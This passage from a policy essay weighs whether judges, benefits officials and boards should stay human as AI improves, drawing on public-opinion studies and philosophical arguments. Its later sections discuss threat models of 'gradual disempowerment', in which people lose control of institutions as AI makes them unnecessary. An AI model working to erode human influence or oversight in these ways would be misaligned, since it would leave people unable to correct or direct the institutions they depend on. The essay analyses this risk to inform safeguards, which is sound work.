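Research on public administration has produced broadly similar findings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a 2025 review, describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich in which people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate, and thought better of AI that supported human officials. In a 2026 article listed by Erasmus University Rotterdam, Arian Henning and Pascal Langenbach report an online experiment in which 4,250 people were asked about placing refugees, allocating childcare and admitting students to university. People again thought automated decisions less fair, but reasons that were specific enough to the individual made decisions seem fairer. The agency's AI already writes a letter explaining each result, and a more personal letter might give claimants some of what they expect from a caseworker.

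Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested reactions to AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Their British participants read descriptions of a service run either by people or with AI. When the description stressed that AI made the service more efficient, trust in government rose, but people felt they had less control. Trust and the sense of control both fell sharply in all three areas when the description stressed that officials couldn't understand the AI's decisions, that government could no longer manage without it, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge it.

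Wuttke and colleagues think that the early success of AI in government could therefore lead to its failure. Early savings would win public support and encourage governments to use more AI, and citizens would notice only later that they had lost control. The experiment compared reactions to different descriptions at one time, so it can't show that opinion will change in this way. But the timing of demand still matters. Claimants may at first be delighted with an agency that answers in minutes, then want people back once it has made a mistake that nobody can explain. By then, the people who knew how to decide a claim may have retired.

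Some evidence suggests that people would choose machines. *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment in which participants could have either a human or an algorithm decide how to redistribute money. Over 60% preferred the algorithm, and not because they were worried about human bias. Yet participants rated the human decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness. If an agency let claimants choose who heard their appeals, most might therefore choose the machine and then like the result less. It isn't obvious whether their choice or their rating should count as what they want.

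Human politicians have had less public support in some surveys than human judges have had in experiments. A survey that IE University in Spain published in 2021 covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, and 51% of the Europeans supported replacing parliamentary seats with algorithms. Opinion varied widely between countries. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), 69% of people in the UK opposed the idea, as did 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany. The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* reports that support was higher among younger adults, at over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34. One survey can't show whether they will keep that opinion as they age.

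The survey question made the idea unusually attractive. According to Pérez-Ortiz's *Will AI replace policymakers?*, it asked about having fewer MPs and giving their seats to an algorithm with access to "your data to maximise your interests". Respondents could say yes because they wanted fewer politicians, or because they liked the idea of a legislator devoted to them. A real algorithm in Parliament would also have to serve people whose interests conflict with theirs. Only a third of Europeans in the same survey would rather have an algorithm than a civil servant decide their welfare payments or approve a work visa. This makes more sense if many respondents were expressing their opinion of politicians than if they were happy to let machines handle routine cases but wanted humans to make the rules. An earlier IE University survey found that one in four would rather have AI than politicians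 make key decisions. TechCentral quotes Diego Rubio, who directed the centre behind that survey, as saying that this probably reflects growing mistrust of governments.

König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found Germans sceptical overall about using AI in politics. In a 2020 survey covering 142 countries, summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), 47% of business and government executives were positive about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. So the people who buy AI systems for an agency may like them more than the people who have to deal with them.

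On balance, people mildly prefer human judges and officials, though much of that preference seems to depend on how the machine does its job. The preference is strongest when the alternative is complete automation. In some countries, a large minority or even a majority tell pollsters they would prefer an algorithm to their MPs. These findings are not a very firm basis for predicting that humans will keep these roles, particularly because most of the people asked had never dealt with a system like the ones they were judging.

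### Why a private preference is a poor guide

Even a strong preference for humans may not have much effect on a shared institution. A customer who wants hand-brewed coffee can buy it while the next customer uses the machine. A citizen can't choose a human legislature just for herself, because the country has one Parliament and whoever sits in it makes law for everyone, whatever they preferred.

Roles that decide individual cases are the most like coffee shop jobs, because each person can choose whether to be served by a human. A benefits agency could ask each person who appeals whether she wants a human panel, and hire enough panel members to meet demand. It couldn't offer the same choice about its board, because it can't pay one claimant under rules written by people and her neighbour under different rules written by a machine. People who want a human board have to express that through votes,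 which convey it poorly.

Elections offer policies in bundles. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, makes this point with an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than the assumption that left-wing voters always chose Lula's policies and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. Voters' opinions therefore don't simply match one candidate's programme. Someone who agrees with a party about hospitals may have to vote for it even though it would abolish a human appeals panel she wants to keep.

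Votes also don't measure how much each person cares. Suppose that one voter in ten claims benefits, and that 80% of claimants and 40% of everyone else want a human panel. Only 44% of voters would then want one, so the claimants would lose a referendum to people who will probably never appeal a decision. A majority with a sentimental attachment to human officials could also impose slow and inaccurate decisions on claimants who would much rather have the machine.

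Legislators are a partial exception, because voters choose them directly. If the law let AI systems stand for Parliament, citizens who wanted human lawmakers could vote for human candidates without a rule reserving seats for humans. Jurors and members of the agency's board aren't elected. To keep humans in those seats, voters have to persuade a minister or Parliament to put them there, and the result will often be a rule that only a human may hold the post. For these roles, relying on public demand may produce the kind of rule it was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule would last only as long as the majority wanted it, which won't satisfy those who think a claimant is owed a human hearing even if most voters have stopped caring.

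## The case for human office-holders on principle

Suppose a benefits agency's AI hears a woman's appeal, finds that the agency had miscounted her savings, pays her and explains why in a clear letter. Anyone who thinks she was still owed a human hearing needs a reason other than the result, which was correct. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested that she was owed a judge who could one day be in her position, a fellow human who recognises her as capable of reasoning, and a person who will answer for the decision. Some also argue that a people whose rules come from a machine no longer governs itself. These process-based reasons are meant to hold however good the machine's results are.

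Daniel Susskind thinks that any argument for keeping humans in office that gives some weight to results would fail if machines performed well enough. An argument that gives results no weight avoids this problem, but anyone who holds it has to accept human office-holders however much worse their results are. He expects that position to become less comfortable as machines improve.

The first half of the test can give the wrong result, because a machine can't do better than make no mistakes. On the agency's figures, people get 8% of appeals wrong and each mistake does €2,000 of harm, so a perfect machine would prevent an average of €160 of harm per appeal. It would also save €99 in decision costs, for a total benefit of €259. Someone who thinks a human hearing is worth €300 is weighing results, yet no machine could be accurate enough to change his mind. Machines have more room to improve where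 people do very badly. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) cites a study of American asylum applications that were assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%, so at least one of them was getting many cases wrong.

### Decisions that come with reasons

The philosopher Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace appeal judges without damaging the rule of law. He starts from the legal theorist Lon Fuller's requirement that officials apply the rules they have announced, because otherwise people can't plan their lives around the law. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks only the result matters, not the process, so he would let a machine replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' do.

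Tasioulas replies that a decision can match the law without following it. He gives the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by checking for snow. An AI would have the same fault if it refused the right claims because they arrived late at night, when ineligible people tend to apply. He also wants the legal reason to have produced the decision, so a justification that a second system writes afterwards would not be enough. According to the Australian Academy of Law's *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), many judges share his intuition that judging means reasoning towards a conclusion and not back from it.

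The argument is that the agency owes a claimant a decision made for good legal reasons that she can understand and challenge, and that a person must decide because AI can't make such a decision. The claim about AI is the weak point. Software of the kind New Zealand uses applies a written rule and could show a claimant which part of it she failed to meet. Tasioulas allows that older, rule-based AI might overcome this difficulty. Newer models can work through a case in words before they answer, although the words may not reflect what produced the answer. Human judges' stated reasons may also not reflect what produced their decisions, and juries usually give no reasons.

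A machine might come to explain its decisions better than a person does. It is good to require an explanation from whoever decides, but this requirement supports reserving the role for a human only until machines can meet it.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, thinks that even a perfectly transparent machine would leave the citizen with nobody to confront, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Tasioulas gives a fuller version of this argument, based on what he calls answerability. A person can answer for a decision only if she was able to weigh the reasons and decide otherwise, and committed herself to the decision she made. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to applying it faithfully, and to the view that it requires this result in this case. AI systems can't make commitments, so they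 can't fill the role if people are entitled to a decision-maker who answers for what she does to them.

Tasioulas thinks a litigant can value this even if she loses and believes the judge was wrong. He cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would rather have the algorithm. Tasioulas takes the offenders' preference as a sign of something valuable, though they could also be hoping a human will go easier on them.

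A cruder version of the argument is that only a person can be punished for a bad decision, by losing her job or her reputation. If these penalties are meant to make officials careful, the argument depends on results, and it fails if a machine is careful without them. But penalties may matter for reasons other than results. When a caseworker wrongly stops a man's payments and then comes to his door to apologise, he may value the apology because it was hard for her to make. A machine gives up nothing by apologising, even if it can write a better apology.

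Defenders of AI judges reply that humans already answer for the machine, because people designed it, chose its training data and decided to use it. A Dutch case gives this argument some support. The government of the Netherlands used automated systems to track welfare benefits with little human involvement, and officials falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. As Sorota notes, the affair contributed to the entire government's resignation in 2021. The ministers had to answer for decisions made partly by software, even though they hadn't personally decided any of the families' cases.

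Tasioulas calls the reply vitally important, but he thinks it describes a different kind of responsibility from a judge's. Ministers answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, while a judge answers to the person in front of her for what she decided about him. The difference is real, but large agencies often fail to answer to individuals in this way even when humans make the decisions. A claimant whose refusal is signed by a caseworker she will never meet is little more able to confront the decision-maker than if an algorithm had refused her.

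This makes the argument much stronger for the appeals panel than for the agency's 100,000 first decisions. People who appeal want someone to answer for a decision, while most people whose claims succeed do not. Tasioulas leaves open the extent to which better results could outweigh answerability, so by Susskind's test the argument can be defeated in principle. In practice, it holds at the appeals panel for anyone who values an answerable judge at more than the €259 per appeal that a perfect machine could save. Where a mistake means years in prison, the machine could save much more, so answerability would have to be worth much more too.

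The argument also doesn't justify reserving any role for humans as such. Tasioulas says that even the advanced systems imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell would lack the autonomy to make commitments, because they would pursue goals they had been given and could not question. But in a footnote he wonders why a truly superintelligent system wouldn't recognise objective values for itself. If one did, and could commit itself to decisions because of them, then by his argument it would have the same claim to be a judge as a person has.

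### Solidarity between rational beings

Tasioulas adds the value of reciprocity, which he has also described as solidarity between beings with a rational nature. Fuller and others had argued that law can create a kind of partnership. A claimant arranges her affairs by a rule she understands, and the official applies that rule because he is committed to it. If they disagree about what it means, they give each other reasons at a hearing. Each uses the capacity to reason and recognises it in the other. A machine that only processes her submissions doesn't recognise anyone, so the claimant loses this relationship even if she wins her case.

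Tasioulas illustrates the difference with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor hurries from one patient to the next, prescribing by trial and error and explaining nothing. The free doctor talks to his patients, learns from them, and won't treat them until he has persuaded them to agree. Tasioulas compares the slave doctor to a machine-learning system, which also learns what works from many past cases.

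But Plato's slave doctors were human, and a person who doesn't listen provides no partnership. The argument therefore supports only those human officials with enough time and interest to have a conversation, and a caseworker with forty files may have neither.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar concern with relationships. They start from theories on which people are free and equal when nobody dominates them or ranks above them, and argue that people who hold these theories have strong reasons to support automation. An official with discretion over someone's rent money has power over her, and she may feel she has to be grateful or polite to keep the money. If software applies the rules instead, she doesn't depend on an official's goodwill.

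Escaping a bad relationship with an official isn't the same as having a good one, but the agency has to decide without knowing which kind its staff will provide. A human panel offers something extra to a claimant who would get a fair and attentive hearing, while one who expects contempt is better off with the machine. The solidarity argument passes Susskind's test in roughly the same way as the argument from answerability, since Tasioulas doesn't claim that it always outweighs results. But it depends on evidence about how officials treat people, so it is less independent of outcomes than it first appears.

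### Judges who could be in the dock

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson looked for an argument that would still work once machines outperformed human experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they defend what they call role-reversibility, which comes to this:

1. In a democracy, those who judge other people should do so as their equals.
2. They are equals in the relevant sense only if their roles could be reversed, so that the judge could one day be subject to a judgment like the one she is making.
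3. A machine can't be a defendant or serve a prison sentence.
4. So a machine should not judge people.

A juror in a theft trial knows that someone could accuse her of theft next year, and that twelve people like her would then decide whether to believe her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this makes the verdict a form of self-rule, and they say the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it also has robot defendants.

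No step in the argument depends on accuracy, so a more accurate machine can't refute it. But anyone who treats it as absolute has to accept all the extra wrongful convictions in Susskind's test. Suppose that juries convicted five of every 100 innocent defendants and a machine would convict only one. Keeping the jury would send four more innocent people to prison so that someone who could have been in their place could judge them. They might reasonably ask who benefits from this kind of equality. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make the more modest claim that role-reversibility is among the best reasons for keeping juries. That leaves room to weigh it against other considerations, but those include results, so a machine's greater accuracy would again count against the jury.

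The argument fits jurors better than career judges. A senior judge with a secure salary is unlikely to claim unemployment benefit or stand trial for shoplifting. If it is enough that the law applies to her too, then a billionaire who rules on benefit claims also passes the test, even though the thought that she could be in the claimant's place is unlikely to affect her decisions. If trading places has to be a realistic prospect, the argument supports giving these roles to people who serve briefly and then return to ordinary life. American juries don't fully meet that standard either, since they exclude non-citizens, who can still be defendants.

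On the more demanding reading, the agency should fill its appeals panel with people who have claimed benefits or could easily need to. A panel of retired lawyers would be human, but not role-reversible in any way a claimant would notice.

### The dignity of the bench

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) focus more on what AI does to judges, whereas discussions of AI and dignity often assume that a machine judge would insult the people it judged. They set aside the intrinsic dignity that every human has, because on the usual understanding nothing can reduce it. Judges also have a social dignity, which they receive on appointment and maintain through their conduct and, to some extent, through robes and ceremony. If a stranger spits near an appeal judge on her way to lunch without knowing who she is, he wrongs her as a person but does not affect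 her standing as a judge.

Tamez and Symons argue that judges' standing depends heavily on reasoning well and giving reasons to the public. A judge who passes on the output of an opaque system stops doing the reasoning and explaining that earned her respect. If courts lose respect, people have less reason to accept rulings that go against them. They conclude that judges may use AI but must keep the final decision. They doubt that AI could replace a trusted colleague even as an adviser, because a judge feels some pressure to reconsider when a person she respects tells her she is wrong.

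They know that courts already tolerate some secrecy. Juries deliberate in private, and judges don't have to give reasons for every ruling. They answer that people trust the procedures behind these decisions and can find the individual responsible. This suggests that their argument depends largely on responsibility.

Tamez and Symons also consider the objection that fairer outcomes might be worth some loss of judicial status. They reply that AI tools currently offer too few benefits to justify the loss, and that judges don't yet understand the tools well enough to catch their errors. These are reasonable points about present systems, but they make the argument depend on results, so a machine that was plainly fairer and easier to understand would overcome both. Prestige isn't a sufficient reason to preserve an office either, since Tamez and Symons accept that a decline in the dignity of some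 social roles could be good. By Susskind's test, the dignity argument fails against a sufficiently good machine unless it also relies on the argument about answerability.

### Formulas, companies and signatures

A sceptic can object that modern states rarely provide what all these arguments demand. A formula sets most people's tax bills. Banks decide who gets a mortgage by applying a policy, and a bank can't go to prison or recognise anyone's rational nature. Sorota describes a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and leave most decisions in between to officials and experts. Central banks, for example, set interest rates with little direct public involvement.

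The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks that a human must make every decision affecting a person's interests, since that view would rule out tax tables as well as AI. But formulas and companies depend on people at some point. Legislators wrote the tax formula and can be asked to defend it, and a bank has directors whom a court can question. Parliament could make an AI system a legal person too, with an insurance fund to compensate its victims, but they would still have no one who had decided their case and was prepared to defend the decision. Sorota would add that deference to experts isn't a good precedent. He thinks it has already made people feel that others decide their fates without acknowledging them, and that AI would make this worse.

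A human can also hold the office without doing what these arguments value. A panel member who only signs what the AI has drafted hasn't weighed the claimant's case, so he has made no commitment that he can answer for, and no conversation has taken place. He might be role-reversible, but his judgement doesn't affect the result. The arguments from principle therefore support a human office-holder only if she studies the case and can realistically decide it differently from the AI.

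### Questions of fact and questions of judgment

In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, security technologist Schneier (2025) proposes a way to decide which roles should stay human. He would give questions of fact to whatever answers them most accurately. If an AI is better at telling whether a tumour is cancerous, patients should want the AI. But he thinks people should keep questions about the right thing to do, especially where values conflict, as in immigration policy or a dispute between someone who wants to play music and a neighbour who wants quiet. Once humans have worked out the rules, machines could apply them and send the hard cases back to people.

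Schneier's distinction between fact and judgment seems to separate the agency's AI, which decides claims, from its board, which sets the rules. The AI establishes whether a claimant has more than €10,000 in savings, and the board judges whether savings should count against her.

Many questions, however, involve both facts and value judgements. Suppose a man with a damaged spine applies for disability benefit. The AI may be able to predict that he can sit for 40 minutes before the pain becomes severe. Whether he is fit for work also depends on how much pain the state may expect him to put up with, and if the rule refers only to "fitness", somebody must decide this in his case. Similarly, if a scan shows a 3% chance of cancer, the figure may be a fact, but whether to operate depends on how the patient weighs the risk of surgery against the risk of a missed tumour.

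Readers raised other difficult cases in comments on Schneier's essay. One said that self-driving cars might kill fewer people than human drivers do, but that society might still find those deaths harder to accept. Another argued that once a society has decided how to combine its members' values, immigration policy could have a best answer, which AI might find more easily than people would. The second reader has a point, because much of policymaking is predicting effects. But choosing how to combine people's values is itself a judgment, and it would determine the decision of a board like Ann, Ben and Cara's, whose majority preferences ran in a circle.

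So the agency would have to apply Schneier's distinction to parts of a decision instead of whole jobs. The AI could report how long the man can sit, and a person could decide how long is enough, preferably in a rule that covers everyone like him.

Even where questions of value can be clearly separated from questions of fact, the distinction doesn't show that humans should decide the questions of value. If a question has no correct answer, neither a machine nor a human can answer it more accurately. The argument for choosing the best performer is then much weaker, but the case for human decision-makers still needs a reason why a community is entitled to settle its own values.

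### A people that governs itself

The argument from democratic authorship gives a reason of principle for keeping humans in office. A people governs itself only if its own members make the basic decisions that bind them. A machine isn't a member, so if it makes those decisions, the people may be well governed but isn't governing itself.

Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* considers a machine that could identify what citizens think and act on it. The essay argues that this still wouldn't be democracy, because nothing ensures that citizens formed those opinions in informed debate as free equals. Democracy is also a process in which citizens decide together and are accountable for what they do. If an agency adopted rules based on a machine's correct prediction of how its board would vote, the rules would be the same as if the board had voted, but the board members would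 not have made them.

Tasioulas draws a comparison with choosing a partner. Someone making that choice has a reason to choose well and a separate reason to make the choice herself. She can have the second reason even if she believes that her parents, or a government data analyst, would choose better. Few people would think her irrational for ignoring the analyst. The comparison is imperfect, because she mostly suffers the consequences of her own mistake, while a majority that makes a bad decision imposes it on people who voted against it.

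No improvement in the machine's performance would make its decisions the people's own, so the argument passes the harder half of Susskind's test. Its defenders also have to accept a smaller loss than defenders of the jury do. A wrongful conviction is a mistake by a standard that everyone shares, but if the board puts faster decisions ahead of higher payments and an AI would have done the reverse, nobody can say how much worse the outcome is without first taking a side. Some outcomes are bad by almost anyone's standard, though, and self-government wouldn't excuse a board that kept making people destitute by accident. Most people would accept some loss of self-government to prevent a famine. The argument therefore gives a strong reason for people to choose the goals, but only a weak one for them to make the 100,000 decisions that apply those goals.

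But a people might use self-government to appoint a machine. If voters elected an AI to the board in a fair election, a rule against it would override their choice in order to protect their right to choose. The best reply depends on whether they could change their minds. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom doesn't allow a person to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give it up for good. A permanent appointment would similarly limit the freedom of future voters, who would never have agreed to it. A four-year appointment that Parliament could end early looks more like appointing a central bank governor.

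On this view, democratic authorship allows machine office-holders as long as people decide whether to have them and remain able to remove them. A law can give Parliament the power to dismiss an AI board, but that power may be very hard to use if, after twenty years, nobody else knows how to run the agency.

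## The case for human roles as a protection of human influence

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of most institutions, not just a benefits agency, without anyone seizing it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of this fear. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as institutions stop needing people. It could happen even if each AI system did what its operator asked. If the fear is justified, the need to protect human influence is a reason to keep people in representative roles, and it has little to do with what any one claimant is owed.

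### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people fairly well at present, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Institutions also can't run without people, so whoever is in charge, even a dictator who needs to staff his police, has to keep enough people healthy, trained and willing to cooperate. Governments that wanted tax revenue and a capable army had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

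Kulveit and colleagues suspect that governments' need for their people protects human influence more than votes do, and that people overlook this need because every government so far has had it. This also weakens their argument, because nobody can measure how much votes would achieve on their own.

Being useful has never been enough by itself to give people political influence. Medieval lords couldn't farm their estates without serfs, who got some protection in return but no vote. People also don't always have to be useful to be looked after. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) cites an estimate that Social Security benefits explain the whole fall in American old-age poverty between 1967 and 2000, from 30% to 13%. Most pensioners no longer work, but no American government could easily stop paying them.

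Pensioners, however, live among workers who expect to grow old. The benefits agency's claimants are in a similar position. The government gets little labour or tax from many of them, but it needs their relatives and neighbours, some of whom will claim benefits one day. Gradual disempowerment would put nearly everyone in the claimants' position at once, leaving hardly anyone whose support the government needed.

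### An economy that needs few workers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, that money goes to the owners of AI instead, and firms have less reason to make what everyone else wants. A strike doesn't threaten a company that can run without the strikers, and a boycott does little harm if the boycotters couldn't afford much anyway. A worker director would also lose influence, since the other directors listen to her partly because the workforce could walk out.

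Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Restrepo's model, in which labour's share of income falls towards zero although total wages hold up, roughly fits this case. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy necessities. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice, because living standards could rise the whole time.

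Human influence might start to decline before machines replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. These teams could drive out people working alone if they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

### A state that lives on AI profits

Today, a government that lets its people become sick or unskilled collects less tax. If most of its revenue came from the profits of AI companies, it would lose little by neglecting everyone else, but a lot by annoying the companies. Carvalho expects governments to make a deal with the AI sector, because income tax would collapse just as more people needed benefits. The companies would pay more and, in return, gain a say in government spending. He also imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food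 and clean its house. The family no longer sells cars or pays wages, so the government has no transactions to tax.

Governments also depend on the police and the army. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse to fire on it, while a machine might not refuse. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, which helped them suppress further unrest. The officers who used it were still human, so the research is evidence that AI can make protest harder, but not that a government can do without human police.

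Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxing AI and sharing out the money, the obvious remedy for lost wages, makes people depend on the state just as the state comes to depend less on them. An agency that now pays 100,000 claims could end up paying nearly everyone in the country. Its board members would then have far more power than any benefits official has today.

### How much oil states can tell us

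Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. People who pay no tax tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), makes the same comparison and urges governments to pass the tax soon, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would make governments more dependent on AI revenue, so it could contribute to the problem it is meant to prevent.

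Neither work tests the comparison against data, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) more cautiously calls the resource curse a hypothesis. Political scientists disagree about it. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and concluded in 2011 that oil had not generally made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which offers some hope that institutions can survive a change in who pays for them if people build them before the change.

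Norway still taxes its citizens, though, and needs them as nurses, teachers and soldiers. So does every other oil state, even if some hire many of their workers from abroad. Oil states therefore show only what happens when a government needs its people's taxes less, and the comparison could easily understate the danger of a government that hardly needs people at all.

### What a human seat could preserve

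Suppose the minister who wants to cut the benefits bill tells the agency to demand an extra document, knowing that many eligible people will give up. An obedient AI adds the demand. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments will want AI partly because a well-controlled system won't challenge its superiors out of personal conviction. A human board can refuse, and its members can resign and tell the newspapers why. But the minister can replace eleven board members more easily than he can overcome delays by hundreds of caseworkers, so reserving a few seats for humans preserves only part of the resistance that a human staff could offer.

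People in these roles also learn what the institution is doing. If an appeals panel hears from fifty people in a month who lost their benefits over the same missing letter, its members know about the problem whether or not the minister wants them to. Without human members, Parliament might have to rely on one AI system to find out what another was doing.

The seats may also keep alive the skill of governing. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions chase visible crises, hand more decisions to AI in order to respond quickly, and so lose the ability to question what the AI recommends. He would require human deliberation on the most important decisions even if people decide worse, because they lose the ability to deliberate if they don't use it. In his model, human capacity C changes each year as follows:

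C(next year) = C × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when people don't use their capacity. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. If the agency delegated everything, its staff would lose 17% of their remaining capacity every year, and more than half of their original capacity within four years.

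The model is weak evidence that this will happen. Nothing in the equation allows capacity to grow, so training and practice can at best slow the decline. Sahoo reports that ordinary safeguards, such as a register of challenges to the AI's decisions, delay the point of no return without preventing it, but the equation more or less guarantees that result. That point comes after 8 to 50 years, depending on the rates he assumes. His historical check is also doubtful, because it puts US spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and about 86% of federal spending, although the federal government spent trillions that year.

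The idea behind the model is still plausible. Carvalho observes that biologists usually start out in the laboratory and historians in the archives, and that senior researchers would struggle to supervise technical work they had never been trained to do. Similarly, a board member who has never decided a claim may not notice when the AI starts deciding them badly. This is a reason to let people decide a few ordinary claims, even though reservation looked least efficient there. If people decided one in fifty, the added cost would be about €0.4 million a year based on the agency's figures, including the harm to 100 more people who would get the wrong answer.

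### A small yearly loss against a lasting one

This argument is based on outcomes. Its supporters want humans in office to guard against what might happen without them, and they would accept a machine if they were sure that replacing humans would do no harm. The argument doesn't depend on a human board benefiting the claimants whose cases it decides. By contrast, someone who thinks she is owed an answerable judge would still want one even if gradual disempowerment were impossible.

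Susskind expects outcome-based arguments for human roles to weaken as machines improve, but the one about protecting human influence may get stronger. The agency needs people less as its AI gets better at its job. A long record of correct decisions doesn't remove the danger, because the AI could apply every rule perfectly while people were losing the ability to change the rules. Human roles would be unnecessary as a safeguard only if the machine could be trusted to preserve human influence.

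Suppose a human board costs c a year more than a machine. Let p be the chance that a lasting failure begins this year without the board, q the chance with it, and L the total harm that such a failure would do. The board is worth its cost if

c < (p − q) × L.

The agency's board costs €1.1 million a year. If the agency failed by wrongly refusing 25,000 people a year, at €2,000 of harm each, the harm would come to €50 million a year. How much the board has to reduce the risk of such a failure to justify its cost depends on how long the failure would last.

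| Years of harm avoided | Total harm avoided | Smallest reduction in yearly risk that justifies the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €50m | 1 in 45 |
| 10 | €500m | 1 in 450 |
| 40 | €2,000m | 1 in 1,800 |

The board has to prevent a lot of failures to be worth having if Parliament would correct each one within a year, but a tiny reduction in risk is enough if nobody could correct the failure for 40 years. Reserving all 100,000 decisions for people would cost €19.9 million a year, so it would have to reduce the yearly risk of even a 40-year failure by about 1 in 100 to be worthwhile. Insurance is therefore a much better argument for reserving a few seats than for reserving all the work.

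The middle row may be the most realistic, because a human board might only postpone the failure. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules requiring human oversight to serve mostly as stopgaps, since the more value is lost under such rules, the more people gain by getting around them.

Nobody knows p or q, so the formula is easy to abuse. If L is large enough, it can justify almost any expense, including a board that does nothing. Anyone who relies on the formula has to explain how the board would reduce the risk. The board might even increase it. Sahoo warns that formal channels for objecting can lend legitimacy to further delegation, because people see that a procedure exists and don't notice that objections rarely succeed. In that case q would be higher than p. The agency might also reduce the risk more by spending the €1.1 million on independent auditors.

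### Doubts about the forecast

The risk is smaller if gradual disempowerment is unlikely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stalled while hospitals, armies and tax offices still needed large human staffs, people would keep much of their influence. This is a good reason to lower p, but not to set it at zero. Carvalho calls his own scenario a tail risk and his essay speculative, but people buy insurance against events they don't expect.

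*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) raises a different doubt. Depending on machines doesn't necessarily disempower people, because they routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This gives the reserved seats a more precise purpose, which is to preserve a way for people to regain influence. The agency can let the AI do nearly everything as long as somebody does that.

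*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry by pointing out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these powers, even if people kept them, would still work once nobody needed the voters.

### Whether the seats would last

The same doubt applies to the reserved seats. Suppose that 30 years from now AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do most of the policing. The agency's human board blocks a cut in benefits that the government and the companies both want. The government could abolish the board, take away its staff or ignore it. In the past it might have feared a general strike, or police officers who sided with the crowd, but it no longer has to. The seats give people formal power, which lasts only while someone has the leverage to defend it. This is the most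 serious objection to the insurance argument, because the seats would fail in exactly the situation they were meant to protect against.

The objection has some historical support. Carvalho, following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, says that European elites gave up wealth and power to democratic states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. If they did so out of fear, later elites may take back that wealth and power once they no longer have unrest to fear.

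The history of the House of Lords suggests that formal powers can last longer than this implies. British landowners kept a veto over legislation there for decades after industry had overtaken land as a source of wealth. They used it to block the budget in 1909, and Parliament removed it two years later, though most hereditary peers kept their seats until 1999. A human board might last as long if it never used its powers to block anything important.

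People could replace the leverage they lose as workers if every citizen owned shares in AI companies, which would then have to answer to them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the capital and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A public fund that kept buying shares in new companies might do better than aristocrats who held on to their land. But share ownership is also a formal power, because shareholders need courts and police to enforce their rights. Those rights may be safer than a board member's, because the very rich rely on the same property law and would be alarmed to see it broken. That could protect citizens' dividends without giving them any influence over institutions such as a benefits agency.

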